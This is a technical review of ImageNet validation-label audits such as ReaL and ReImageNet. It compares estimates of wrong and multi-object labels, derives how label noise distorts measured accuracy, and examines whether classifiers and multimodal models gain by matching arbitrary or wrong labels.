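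ReaL has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The raters' answers supported no class for the other 3,163. For 90% of the images with ReaL labels, those labels include the original one. If the images without ReaL labels also count as faulty, 15.7% of the original labels are faulty under ReaL.

### Asking twice

Tsipras and colleagues used two rounds of human judgment on their 10,000 images. In the first, they asked annotators about each candidate label separately. For the second, they kept mainly the candidates that at least half the annotators had accepted. They also kept less popular candidates that were far from the original label in WordNet, since these might refer to a different object. They skipped the second round for images whose original label was clearly ahead of every other candidate.

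In the second round, nine annotators saw each image with its remaining candidate labels together. They chose one label for each object and said which object was the main one. Annotators often disagreed about an object's name, so Tsipras and colleagues had to work out which labels referred to the same object. If one annotator chose "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another chose "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", the image has two objects, and both terrier labels refer to the same dog.

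The study found 2,156 images with more than one object. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the original label did not describe the main object. Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. They accepted far fewer labels for the same object when they had to choose among them than when they judged each one separately.

### ReImageNet: a fresh start

For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators themselves instead of hiring anonymous workers. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, usually about seven to a group, so an annotator could learn one group at a time. Before labeling a group, the annotator studied its images, looked up the differences between similar classes, and wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table. The annotators settled difficult definitions with the researchers in a group chat.

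The annotators then drew a box around each object they noticed and gave it one or more labels. A detection model suggested up to five boxes per image, and OpenCLIP listed the 20 classes it ranked most likely, with example photographs of each. The annotators could ignore these suggestions and choose any class. They could also mark a box "not sure" or record that the image contained no ImageNet class.

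Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the rules once and then apply them, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a television counts if it is visible only in a mirror. They added tags for toys, drawings and reflections, and revised class definitions as they went. They also gave the same images to several annotators without telling them, which exposed careless work and gaps in the rules.

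The biggest change to the labeling rules concerned small objects. At first, annotators had to label every object they could find. In one photograph of a balloon, this included a minivan and its wheel, which are recognizable only after zooming in, and then mostly from context. The labels were starting to depend on how hard each annotator looked, so the rules now cover only objects that stand out immediately. Annotators are going through the images a second time with the final rules and suggestions from stronger models. Volkov and colleagues expect only small changes.

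In the current version, 28,685 images, or 57%, have exactly one valid label, the original one. The original label is wrong in 6,036 images, or 12%. Of these, 2,763 have one other valid label, 1,387 have several, and 1,886 (3.8% of all images) contain no ImageNet class.

### Why the counts differ

| Audit | Images that people checked | Labels counted as faulty | Multi-object images |
|---|---|---|---|
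| MNIST, Northcutt and colleagues | 100 of 10,000 | 0.15% | Not applicable |
| CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues | 275 of 10,000 | 0.54% | None found |
| ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 of 50,000 | 5.8% | 11.0% of flagged images |
| ImageNet, Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, ReaL | 24,889 of 50,000 | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% |

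Volkov and colleagues compare their 33.3% with the other multi-object figures in the table and with 18.3% from a 2020 reannotation by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues. The lowest figure, 11.0%, is not really comparable because it covers only the 5,440 images that confident learning flagged, of which 597 were counted as multi-object. Nobody counted multi-object images among the other 44,560 in the main audit.

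ReaL's 14.9% is low partly because an image kept only its original label whenever all six models chose that label, even if it showed several objects. A photograph of a large, obvious dog on a sofa would probably have kept only "dog". Among the images that raters did see, about 30% ended up with several labels.

Proposal lists have a similar effect, because raters can't accept a class that isn't listed. Northcutt and colleagues offered one alternative per image and ReaL offered about seven, while ReImageNet's annotators could choose from all 1,000 classes. Models also tend to propose large, central objects, so lists are most likely to omit small objects in the background.

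The minimum size at which an object counts is a matter of convention. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their original rule of labeling everything. Some tiny objects labeled under that rule may still be in the data, and if so, the second pass could lower the figure.

Some of ReImageNet's "multi-object" images contain only one labeled object. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, and ImageNet has a class for each, so a photograph of a single agaric gets two labels. A woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". Of the 16,666 images with several labels, 912 have no second box with a label of its own. Excluding them lowers the share of multi-object images from 33.3% to 31.5%.

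Class definitions also affect the count of wrong labels. WordNet defines the class "ear" as the spike of a cereal plant, but most of the validation images show corn on the cob or other forms of corn. An auditor who applied WordNet's definition strictly might reject most of the class. ReImageNet's annotators based their definitions on the validation images, and Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class rather than discard its images. These choices make the labels more usable, but some labels then count as correct because the definition was changed to fit them.

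Finally, the same human answers can produce very different counts, depending on the rule for calling a label wrong. The 2.7% for Tsipras and colleagues, or 269 images, combines 150 whose original label no annotator accepted in the first round with 119 whose original label no annotator chose in the second. One vote out of nine was enough to keep a label from being counted as wrong. If a label is instead wrong whenever it is missing from the final list of objects, the number rises to at least 1,484, about 15% of the images, according to the comparison by Volkov and colleagues.

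### Where the reannotations disagree

The audits often reject different labels, so strictness alone doesn't explain these differences. In their 2024 study of ImageNet's flaws, Kisel and colleagues collected the corrections available at the time. More than one study had reviewed 57% of the validation images, but only 33% of the validation set had received identical labels from every study that reviewed it. Where the studies agreed, the original label was correct about 94% of the time.

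ReaL and ReImageNet are the only two reannotations in the table that cover the whole validation set. Guo compared them on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision:

| | ReImageNet: label correct | ReImageNet: label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL: label correct | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| ReaL: label wrong | 4,448 | 3,008 |

They agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of these images. Because both accept most labels, they would still have agreed on about 77% if each had rejected as many labels as it did, but at random. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one of them rejects, they both reject only 31%.

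ReaL rejects more labels mainly because its raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the images. For many of these images, the raters may have been unsure about the original label without any reason to think it was wrong. ReImageNet's annotators had more training and no time limit, and they could mark an object that none of ReaL's models had proposed.

Depending on the reannotation, 11% or 15% of these images are mislabeled. Only 6% are mislabeled according to both, and 20% according to at least one. The 12% from ReImageNet is probably the best single estimate, but it is much less certain than the precise count of 6,036 makes it seem.

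### Non-experts and wildlife

Animals account for much of the difficulty in checking labels. ReImageNet's annotators included dog enthusiasts but no wildlife experts, so they relied on iNaturalist's expert-verified photographs. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough to tell similar species apart. ReaL had the same weakness. It was no better than the original labels on closely related classes, and when Beyer and colleagues asked people to review the remaining disagreements between models and labels, non-experts could not settle some of them.

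An earlier version of ReImageNet gives a rough idea of what non-experts might be missing. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reannotated 625 classes, leaving out most wildlife because it was too difficult, and found that 13.8% of the original labels were wrong. In the full version, which includes the wildlife, the figure is 12.1%. If the labels for the first 625 classes have not changed much, only about 9% of the labels in the other 375 classes count as wrong.

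Animal photographs may really have better labels, since many came from expert websites. But non-experts are also less likely to notice a wrong label in them. An expert had to count the ferrets labeled "polecat", and one class can't show how common such errors are. The wrong-label rate for wildlife is therefore the least reliable part of ReImageNet's count.

Expert annotators would not be able to settle every label. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on someone's skin. One was taken at what looks like a festival, so the cream is probably body paint. The other was taken on a beach, so it is probably sunscreen. Either label could fit either picture, and the annotators had to guess from the background.

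### Do suggestions steer the annotators?

Model suggestions help people notice objects and remember unfamiliar classes, but can lead them to accept an answer they would never have thought of themselves. Volkov and colleagues list this influence as a possible source of bias in ReImageNet, even though the annotators did not know which model a suggestion came from.

When the given label and the model's alternative are both wrong, people in a hurry seem to pick the one that looks closer. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, one ImageNet photograph had the label "tick", and the model's alternative was "scorpion". The workers who reviewed it chose "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. On the flagged images that both groups reviewed, workers preferred the model's class 25% of the time and more careful reviewers 18% of the time. The careful reviewers answered "neither"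 more often, at 11% compared with 6%.

Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of a stronger model by sending images back for a second review if their own annotators had rejected the original label. Annotators saw four answers in random order, without their sources: the first-round annotation, the original label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

For about half of these images, GPT-4o had given a usable answer that conflicted with the first-round annotation. Annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 53% of these conflicts when the image had one label and 50% when it had several.

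Volkov and colleagues take this as evidence that people and models work better together than alone. The model caught many mistakes by trained annotators but was wrong too often to replace them. This interpretation seems reasonable, especially since the annotators did not know which answer was the model's. But the same result would be expected if people simply tended to accept plausible suggestions. To separate the two explanations, one could have annotators revisit the same images with no suggestions, or mix in suggestions known to be wrong.

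The 50% also covers only the disputed images, which were among the hardest in the set, so it is not an error rate for the whole reannotation. The annotators made changes in GPT-4o's favor on nearly 800 images, or about 2.5% of the 31,250 in the study.

### Models as judges

Newer models can check labels without annotators. Guo tested two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges of ImageNet's original labels. Guo gave each model a photograph, the definition of its original label, and up to four alternatives proposed by other image models. A label counted as wrong only if both judges rejected it.

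Guo scored the judges against ReImageNet. Precision is the share of the labels they rejected that are also wrong according to ReImageNet, and recall is the share of all labels wrong according to ReImageNet that the judges rejected. The table also gives precision and recall for ReaL.

| Images | Wrong labels | Judges' precision | Judges' recall | ReaL's precision | ReaL's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
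| Random | 11% | 68% | 47% | 36% | 56% |
| Eight image models all fail | 51% | 83% | 66% | 69% | 82% |
| One model fails on all 324 zoomed crops | 49% | 90% | 72% | 66% | 81% |

On random images, the judges missed more than half of the wrong labels, and about a third of the labels they rejected were correct. Their precision was higher on images that other models get wrong, even though they rejected about 11% of the correct labels in these difficult sets, compared with about 3% among random images. Precision rose because half the labels in the difficult sets were wrong, so a rejection was more likely to be right. Good results on difficult images therefore don't show that the judges could audit an entire benchmark.

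The judges' rejections matched ReImageNet's more often than ReaL's did, although ReaL caught more of the wrong labels. The judges are not necessarily more accurate than ReaL's raters, because ReImageNet only approximates the truth. Its annotators also worked with model suggestions, so they and the judges may share some mistakes. Guo found that hiding the suggested alternatives from the judges made little difference, which rules out showing them to the judges as a source of shared mistakes but leaves other possible sources.

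Guo also tested one human annotator on 30 images for which ReaL and ReImageNet agreed on whether the original label was correct. The annotator gave a definite answer for 29 of them, accepting all 15 correct labels but also 4 of the 14 wrong ones. Like the judges on random images, this person was more likely to accept a wrong label than to reject a correct one. ReImageNet's annotators may have had the same tendency, because they worked class by class and so knew each image's original label before choosing their own.

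## How do faulty labels change a measured accuracy?

A wrong label lowers a model's measured accuracy when the model gives the right answer, and raises it when the model predicts that same wrong label. The overall effect depends on how often each happens.

### The simplest case

Suppose every image shows one object from one of K classes, a model predicts the true class with probability a, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong. Assume that the model is equally accurate on mislabeled and correctly labeled images, and that wrong labels and wrong predictions are both spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes.

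The model can match a label in two ways. It can give the right answer to an image with a correct label, which has probability a(1 − e). Or the model and the label can both be wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e, and happen to agree, which has probability 1/(K − 1). Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

If 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, as ReImageNet found, a model that is right 95% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12/999, or 83.6%. The model loses 11.4 points on mislabeled images that it classifies correctly. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the model's wrong answers match wrong labels on only about six images in a million. The measured accuracy is 84.5% with Guo's figure of 11.1%, which excludes images with unsure annotations, and 80.1% with ReaL's 15.7%.

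Collecting the terms in a turns the formula into a straight line:

measured accuracy = a(1 − eK/(K − 1)) + e/(K − 1)

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (2021) proves the same linear formula but presents it as an error rate, for which the last term should be e. The slope here is about 0.88, so wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between models. If a model's true accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, its true error falls by 40%, but its measured accuracy rises only from 83.6% to 85.4% and its measured error falls by 11%.

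On MNIST the same effect is tiny in percentage points but large relative to the remaining errors. If 0.15% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true error of 0.10% has a measured error of 0.25%.

A perfect model would score 1 − e, or 88% in the ImageNet example. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is also the maximum score when wrong labels are spread unevenly. The proof assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class, and that each class's correct label is more common than any one wrong label.

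In tests by Volkov and colleagues, the supervised classifier EVA-02 matched 90.7% of ImageNet's original labels. This is above the ceiling, and under the formula it would mean a true accuracy of 103%, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be false for ImageNet. An uneven spread of errors can't explain much of the excess. Even if the 95% model always chose the same wrong class as the label when both were wrong, its measured accuracy would rise by only 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.6 percentage points.

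This result depends on the assumption that the model's errors are independent of the labeling errors. The model would score 83% if all its errors fell on correctly labeled images, but 93% if they all fell on mislabeled images and matched the wrong labels. Knowing the share of wrong labels is therefore not enough to correct a model's score.

### Images with several valid labels

A model can also be marked wrong for a valid answer when the original label is correct. If an image has m valid labels and the model predicts one of them at random, it matches the original label 1/m of the time. Annotators found eight ImageNet classes in the photograph of a computer mouse, so the model would match that image's original label one time in eight.

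ReImageNet's label counts allow a rough estimate of how much this could lower measured accuracy over the whole benchmark. Of its 16,666 images with several valid labels, 8,463 have two, 4,082 have three and 4,121 have four or more. On these images, a random choice among the valid labels would match the original label about 39% of the time, if the original were always one of them. A model that always named an object in the image, chosen at random from those present, would score about 72% against the original labels on the images that have any valid label.

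Real models don't choose among an image's objects at random. Volkov and colleagues found that on the images with several labels, EVA-02's answer fits the largest object 59% of the time and the fifth-largest only 10% of the time. Models are also fairly good at choosing the object that the original label names. Tsipras and colleagues compared many models on their reannotated images and found that top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on multi-object images, whereas random choice would lower it by 50 points or more. When they counted an answer as correct if it matched the label of any object in the image, the gap nearly disappeared, which means that most of the apparent difficulty of these images came from the scoring.

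### Multi-label accuracy

The measure that Tsipras and colleagues used is multi-label accuracy. To define it, let Lᵢ be the set of valid labels for image i, and let pᵢ be the model's first choice. Some classes are equivalent, such as "laptop" and "notebook", so let Lᵢ* be Lᵢ together with every class equivalent to one of its members. Then

multi-label accuracy = (1/|I|) Σ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ*]

The sum runs over the set I of images that have at least one valid label, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is one of the image's valid labels and 0 if it isn't. If each image's only valid label were its original one, this would be top-1 accuracy.

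Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared top-1 and top-5 accuracy with multi-label accuracy. Three of the researchers reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models gave on about 40,000 images, half from ImageNet's validation set. On ImageNet, multi-label accuracy was higher than top-1 accuracy by a median of 8.9 points and lower than top-5 accuracy by a median of 7.4 points. Top-5 accuracy is too generous partly because a model that can't tell turtles apart can list all five of ImageNet's turtle classes and be marked correct.

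Researchers apply the definition in slightly different ways. Some class overlaps apply in only one direction. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, accept "tusker", an animal with tusks, for an image labeled "African elephant", but not the reverse, because an animal labeled "tusker" might be a boar.

Measured accuracy also depends on how images without any valid label are treated. ReaL and ReImageNet leave them out, but Kisel and colleagues counted every answer to them as correct in their partial reannotation. GPT-4o scored 82.4% under that rule and would have scored 81.6% if those images had been left out.

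### ReImageNet's new scores

Volkov and colleagues sort the validation images by the number of valid labels, writing S for one, M for several and N for none. They add a plus if the original label is valid and a minus if it isn't. The table gives multi-label accuracy in each category for four models. GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2026. SigLIP2-g matches images to text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, while EffNet-L2 and EVA-02 are supervised classifiers.

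| Images | Number | GPT-5.4 | SigLIP2-g | EffNet-L2 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S+ | 28,685 | 80.9% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| S− | 2,763 | 46.1% | 42.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| M+ | 15,279 | 80.6% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| M− | 1,387 | 40.2% | 35.3% | 31.9% | 29.8% |
| All but N, new labels | 48,114 | 77.64% | 88.99% | 90.52% | 91.38% |
| All but N, original labels | 48,114 | 72.54% | 86.74% | 89.82% | 91.33% |
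| Change | | +5.10 | +2.25 | +0.70 | +0.05 |

The new score excludes the 1,886 images in N. Removing them alone raises GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original labels from 71.3% to 72.5%, so comparing the new score with its original accuracy on all 50,000 images would overstate the effect of the new labels.

Both wrong labels and missing labels had lowered GPT-5.4's score. Its gain of 5.1 points amounts to about 2,450 images. The model gives a valid answer to about 1,830 of the mislabeled images, so at least 620 of the newly correct answers must come from M+. In those cases, the original label was valid but the model identified something else in the picture.

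A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when corrected labels change whether many of its answers count as correct. EVA-02's score hardly changes because the credit it loses for matching wrong labels offsets the credit it gains for valid answers. In the partial reannotation by Kisel and colleagues, nearly 6% of its answers went from correct to incorrect, and almost as many went from incorrect to correct. Some of the second group were answers to images without a valid label, which automatically counted as correct.

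Each image in S+ and S− has one valid label, as the simple formula assumes. Across the two sets, 8.8% of the original labels are wrong and EVA-02's true accuracy is 91.5%. From these figures, the formula predicts that EVA-02 will match 83.5% of the original labels. It actually matches at least 88.4%, counting only its correct answers on S+ and no matches with wrong labels. The prediction is too low because EVA-02 is right on 97% of the correctly labeled images but only 36% of the mislabeled ones.

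Mislabeled images are probably harder for both people and models to recognize, which would help explain why they were mislabeled. But mistakes in the new labels may account for some of the models' low accuracy on these images. After the second review by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 34% to 55%, though seeing the model's answers may have swayed the annotators.

GPT-5.4's score also depends on how it gave its answers. It described each image in its own words without seeing the list of classes, and software then chose the class name closest in meaning. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without the list. Against the original labels, it scored 70.9% without the list. It scored 76.4% with the list, when software mapped any answer outside it to the nearest class. This 5.5-point difference is about as large as GPT-5.4's gain from better labels.

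### One model, four multi-label accuracies

Multi-label accuracy still depends on who decided which labels are valid. Volkov and colleagues scored several models on four earlier reannotations as well as their own. The table leaves out the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, which provides labels only for the 5,440 images that confident learning flagged:

| Reannotation | Images scored | Original labels rejected | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
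|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 2.3% | 78.2% | 96.3% |
| ReImageNet | 48,114 | 8.6% | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 9.7% | 77.5% | 91.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 15.3% | 73.9% | 84.7% |

The percentages of rejected labels exclude images for which the reannotators found no valid label. EVA-02's accuracy varies by almost 12 points across the reannotations, and it scores lower when the reannotators reject more of the original labels, as one would expect of a model that usually agrees with those labels. GPT-5.4 agrees with them less often, and its accuracy varies by only about 4 points. Differences between the sets of images don't explain EVA-02's variation, because with ReImageNet's labels it scores about 91% on the images from each of the other three reannotations in the table.

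A rise from top-1 to multi-label accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the reannotators were. EVA-02 even scores lower with the labels from Tsipras and colleagues. Their untrained annotators voted for one label per object, which probably removed some correct labels for animals that only experts can identify.

### Reviewing the mistakes that remain

Another approach is to examine a model's mistakes directly. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this for ViT-3B, a large supervised classifier with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They used the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had reannotated. ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy on these images was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

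Of these, 221 were answers that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged them. A panel of five reviewed each one, searching the web when necessary and discussing every image they disagreed on. For one image, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the city's taxis, and accepted the answer. The panel then reviewed the remaining mistakes, including answers that Shankar and colleagues had already rejected.

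The panel found that 298 of the 676 answers (44%) were valid, unclear, or marked wrong because of a faulty label. Multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%. The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be major, meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. The others were minor, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs.

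A top-1 accuracy of 89.5% implies about 2,100 errors in 20,000 images. Only about a third of these still counted as errors under the first multi-label annotations, and only about 155, or 0.8% of the images, were major mistakes. A more accurate model, Greedy Soups, gave 198 new answers that counted as mistakes, but 92 of them were valid or were for images with faulty labels.

Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check images on which the model agreed with a wrong label, so their review could raise a score but was unlikely to lower it. The 97.9% may therefore be too high. It also builds on a reannotation that accepted nearly all the original labels.

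Peychev and colleagues later automated much of this analysis and applied it to 962 models. Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. The share of errors that were severe fell as top-1 accuracy rose, so top-1 accuracy was still informative even though it understated the models' performance.

### Is it too lenient to accept any valid label?

Multi-label accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognize some objects. If a photo of a cluttered desk has eight valid labels, any one of them counts as correct, so a model that always answers "desk" for such photos never has to recognize the mouse. Volkov and colleagues themselves call the measure permissive and warn against comparing it directly with the single-label scores of the past decade.

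On images with a single valid label, where the rule can't be lenient, EVA-02 scores 91.5%, compared with 91.4% on all images with a valid label. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% and 77.6%. Accuracy also doesn't rise much with the number of valid labels. EVA-02 is right on 90.7% of images with two labels and 92.3% of those with six or more. Volkov and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of crowded scenes with many small objects offsets the extra chances to be right. If so, the lenient rule does help models on these images, even though the averages don't show it.

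Volkov and colleagues cropped the photographs using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects, so that each test image would again have one right answer. They discarded boxes that overlapped another box, and expanded each remaining one in all four directions as far as possible without touching any other. This produced 38,628 expanded crops, each with exactly one annotated object and covering 82% of the original image on average. They also tested 96,051 tight crops, one for every box, which cover 33% of the image on average.

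| Test | Gemma 4 | SigLIP2-g | EffNet-L2 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, any valid label | 75.4% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| Expanded crop, one object | 65.8% | 78.9% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Tight crop | 59.7% | 71.4% | 59.1% | 58.0% |

This test omits GPT-5.4 because of the cost of computing, so Gemma 4 is the only multimodal language model in the table. All four models lose between 10 and 14 points on the expanded crops. An image with only one box should yield a crop of the whole image, so the loss on the crops that differ from the original photographs must be larger.

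The lower scores fit the objection that models often get credit for identifying the easiest object in a scene. But lenient scoring can't explain the whole drop, because cropping also removes context and requires models to identify small background objects that nobody would name in the full photograph. The results on tight crops suggest that context matters a great deal. EVA-02 loses 33 points on them and SigLIP2-g loses 18, perhaps because supervised classifiers are trained on whole images and rarely on small objects cut out of their surroundings.

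Volkov and colleagues also tried a stricter scoring rule without altering the photographs. Annotators had marked some objects as dominant, meaning that a viewer notices them at once. In 323 images with several valid labels, all the dominant objects belonged to one class, and only that class counted as correct. EVA-02 scored 74% on these images, plus or minus about 5 points because the sample is small. On multi-label images in general, its prediction matches a valid label 91% of the time. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that EVA-02 often gets credit for predicting an object that is in the picture but is not the one a person would notice first.

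## Can a model gain by matching wrong or arbitrary labels?

EVA-02 matches more of ImageNet's original labels than are correct according to ReImageNet. If ReImageNet is right, EVA-02 must be matching wrong labels more often than it would by chance. This is possible because the same procedure produced both the training and validation labels, as Tsipras and colleagues note. A model trained on more than a million of these labels learns what whippets and hammers look like, but it can also learn which label the procedure tends to give a photograph when several are valid, and which mistakes the procedure tends to repeat.

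### Which habits can a model use?

A model can't gain from random label errors, because nothing in the photograph predicts them. A systematic pattern in the labeling helps only if it correlates with something visible in the images. Tsipras and colleagues looked at pairs of classes that annotators could not tell apart. Models still did well on some pairs, probably because the image searches for the two classes had returned visibly different photographs. On other pairs, no model did much better than chance at choosing between the two classes.

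A model gains by repeating a labeling mistake only if the wrong label is also the most common one for that kind of image. Many photographs in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, which WordNet defines as a striped domestic cat, show tigers, which have a separate class. Kisel and colleagues (2024) found that OpenCLIP classified 24% of the training images labeled "tiger cat" as tigers, along with 99% of those labeled "tiger". With about 1,300 training images per class, that makes roughly 310 tigers labeled "tiger cat" and 1,290 labeled "tiger". Given a picture of a tiger, a model will match more labels by answering "tiger", unless something else in the picture separates the two groups. A model does gain by calling a kayak a canoe, because ImageNet has no kayak class.

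A model can also gain by learning which of two valid labels an image is more likely to have. ImageNet has classes for both "military uniform" and "pickelhaube", a spiked Prussian helmet that people in photographs usually wear with a uniform. Suppose that 45 of the 50 photographs found by searching for "pickelhaube" also show a uniform, but only 5 of the 50 found by searching for "military uniform" also show a pickelhaube. Of the 50 photographs that show both, 45 have the label "pickelhaube". A model that always answers "pickelhaube" for these photographs matches the label 90% of the time, while one that picks at random between the two valid labels matches it 50% of the time.

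### The unbiased oracle

Beyer and colleagues tried to measure how much models gain from such habits. They compared models with an "unbiased oracle", an imaginary model that picks one of an image's valid labels at random. They took the valid labels from ReaL and excluded images whose original label was not among them.

They compared models with the oracle on 253 classes where the oracle scored below 90%. They excluded closely related animal classes, where ReaL's raters often made mistakes. Five of the classes show the range. VGG-16 is an older network, and Noisy Student was one of the best models at the time.

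| Class | Oracle | VGG-16 | Noisy Student | Classes that most often appear with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% | Monitor (87%), keyboard (78%) |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% | Car wheel (40%), grille (17%) |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100.0% | German shepherd (5%), holster (5%) |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% | Zucchini (20%), bell pepper (9%) |
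| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100.0% | Chain (12%), sweatshirt (2%) |

Beyer and colleagues argue that no model could beat the oracle if the procedure had chosen the original label at random from the valid ones. This is true of average accuracy over all images, but not of accuracy on a single class. A model that answered "desktop computer" for every image containing one would score 100% on that class without having learned anything about the procedure. It would lose accuracy on images that contain a desktop computer but are labeled "monitor", "desk" or "computer keyboard". The 71.1% on desktop computers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

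The comparison across all 253 classes is better evidence. Beyer and colleagues sorted each model's class accuracies, and the oracle's, from lowest to highest, and the best models were above the oracle at every rank. A model that merely favored some classes over others would have fallen below the oracle at the low end.

Beating the oracle still doesn't prove that a model has learned anything improper, because some of a photograph's valid labels are usually more likely than others to be the original one. Someone who photographs a dog in a muzzle and posts the picture under "muzzle" has usually made the muzzle easy to see. A person who guessed from the picture what the photographer had in mind would also beat the oracle.

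A learned association can also lower a model's accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues show a photograph of a mouse, a desk, a monitor and a screen, for which ViT-3B predicted "desktop computer", although there is none in the picture. They put 14% of the model's 378 remaining mistakes into a category for spurious correlations, which includes predictions that fit the surroundings but not the objects themselves.

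### Smaller gains on better labels

If models increasingly gained by matching arbitrary or wrong labels, their accuracy on the original labels would rise faster than their accuracy on better ones. Beyer and colleagues ordered their models by ImageNet accuracy and split them in half. Each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half and 0.51 points in the stronger half. The difference between the slopes was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

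A newly matched label adds nothing to ReaL accuracy if the model had already given another valid answer, or if ReaL rejects the label. Noisy Student and BiT-L, another strong model, have almost identical ReaL accuracies, 90.55% and 90.54%, but Noisy Student matches the original label on about 415 more images (0.8 points). Some of those images may be among the 3,163 that ReaL leaves out. Others may have correct labels that ReaL's raters failed to recognize, which would also flatten the slope.

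Beyer and colleagues conclude that models achieved a significant part of the recent progress on ImageNet by exploiting biases in the labeling procedure. But their data also show that models got better at correcting the original labels, which a model that only copied the procedure could not do. When a model's prediction differed from the original label and only one of the two was correct under the ReaL labels, the prediction was the correct one less than half the time for early models and more than half the time for the best recent ones.

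### What is the main object?

The framing of a photograph could explain much of the accuracy models gain on multi-object images. If the original label names the obvious subject and a model identifies that subject, its match with the label is legitimate. Tsipras and colleagues could test this against their annotators' choices of main object.

Those choices are compatible with this explanation for about 70% of the multi-object images. In the other 650, most annotators chose a different object from the one in the original label, so a model that used the framing as people do would do badly. The models still matched the original label on these images much more often than they would have by naming one of the objects at random.

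The pickelhaube photographs are among these cases. Annotators agreed that the helmet was there but called the uniform the main object, and the models still answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that models detect which objects tend to appear in images of which class, which may fail outside ImageNet. But a person writing a caption might well mention the unusual helmet before the uniform, so the models' answer may reflect how people describe pictures as well as how ImageNet's creators collected them. The answer is valid either way, and the only objection is that top-1 accuracy rewards it over another valid answer.

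The annotators' choice of main object matched the original label for only about 80% of the 10,000 images in the study, although the original label was always among the few options they saw. EfficientNet-B7, the best model in the study, chose from 1,000 classes and matched 84.6% of the labels in the full validation set. Part of the difference comes from expertise, since the annotators confused dog breeds more than the models did.

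ReImageNet allows a similar check on newer models. On the 323 images with a single dominant class, Volkov and colleagues report scores of 80% for GPT-5.4 and 82% for Gemma 4, compared with 74% for EVA-02 and 63% for EffNetV2, both supervised classifiers. Overall, though, EVA-02 is much more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. These results would fit if training on ImageNet's labels made models less likely to name the object that people notice first. But the sample is small, and the pattern is not uniform, since the multimodal model Qwen3-VL scored only 68%.

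### Counting the matches with wrong labels

Matching a wrong label is harder to defend than choosing between valid ones. Volkov and colleagues do not report how often each model matches a wrong label, but subtraction from their accuracy figures gives a minimum.

EVA-02 matches the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114 images that have at least one valid label, or about 43,940 images. The original label is valid on 43,964 of the 48,114, and EVA-02 gives a valid answer on about 42,570 of those. Every match with a valid label is a valid answer, so at most about 42,570 of the matches fall on these images. At least 1,370 or so must therefore fall on the other 4,150 images, whose original label is wrong according to ReImageNet.

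| Model | Original labels matched | Valid answers where the original label is right | Minimum matches with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 43,940 | 42,570 | 1,370 |
| EffNet-L2 | 43,220 | 42,110 | 1,110 |
| SigLIP2-g | 41,730 | 41,150 | 580 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34,900 | 35,530 | No bound |

EVA-02 therefore matches at least 33% of these wrong labels. It gives a valid answer on 34% of the same images, so it matches at most 66%. Swaps between equivalent classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", should not inflate the count, provided that ReImageNet's criteria for wrong original labels also exclude them.

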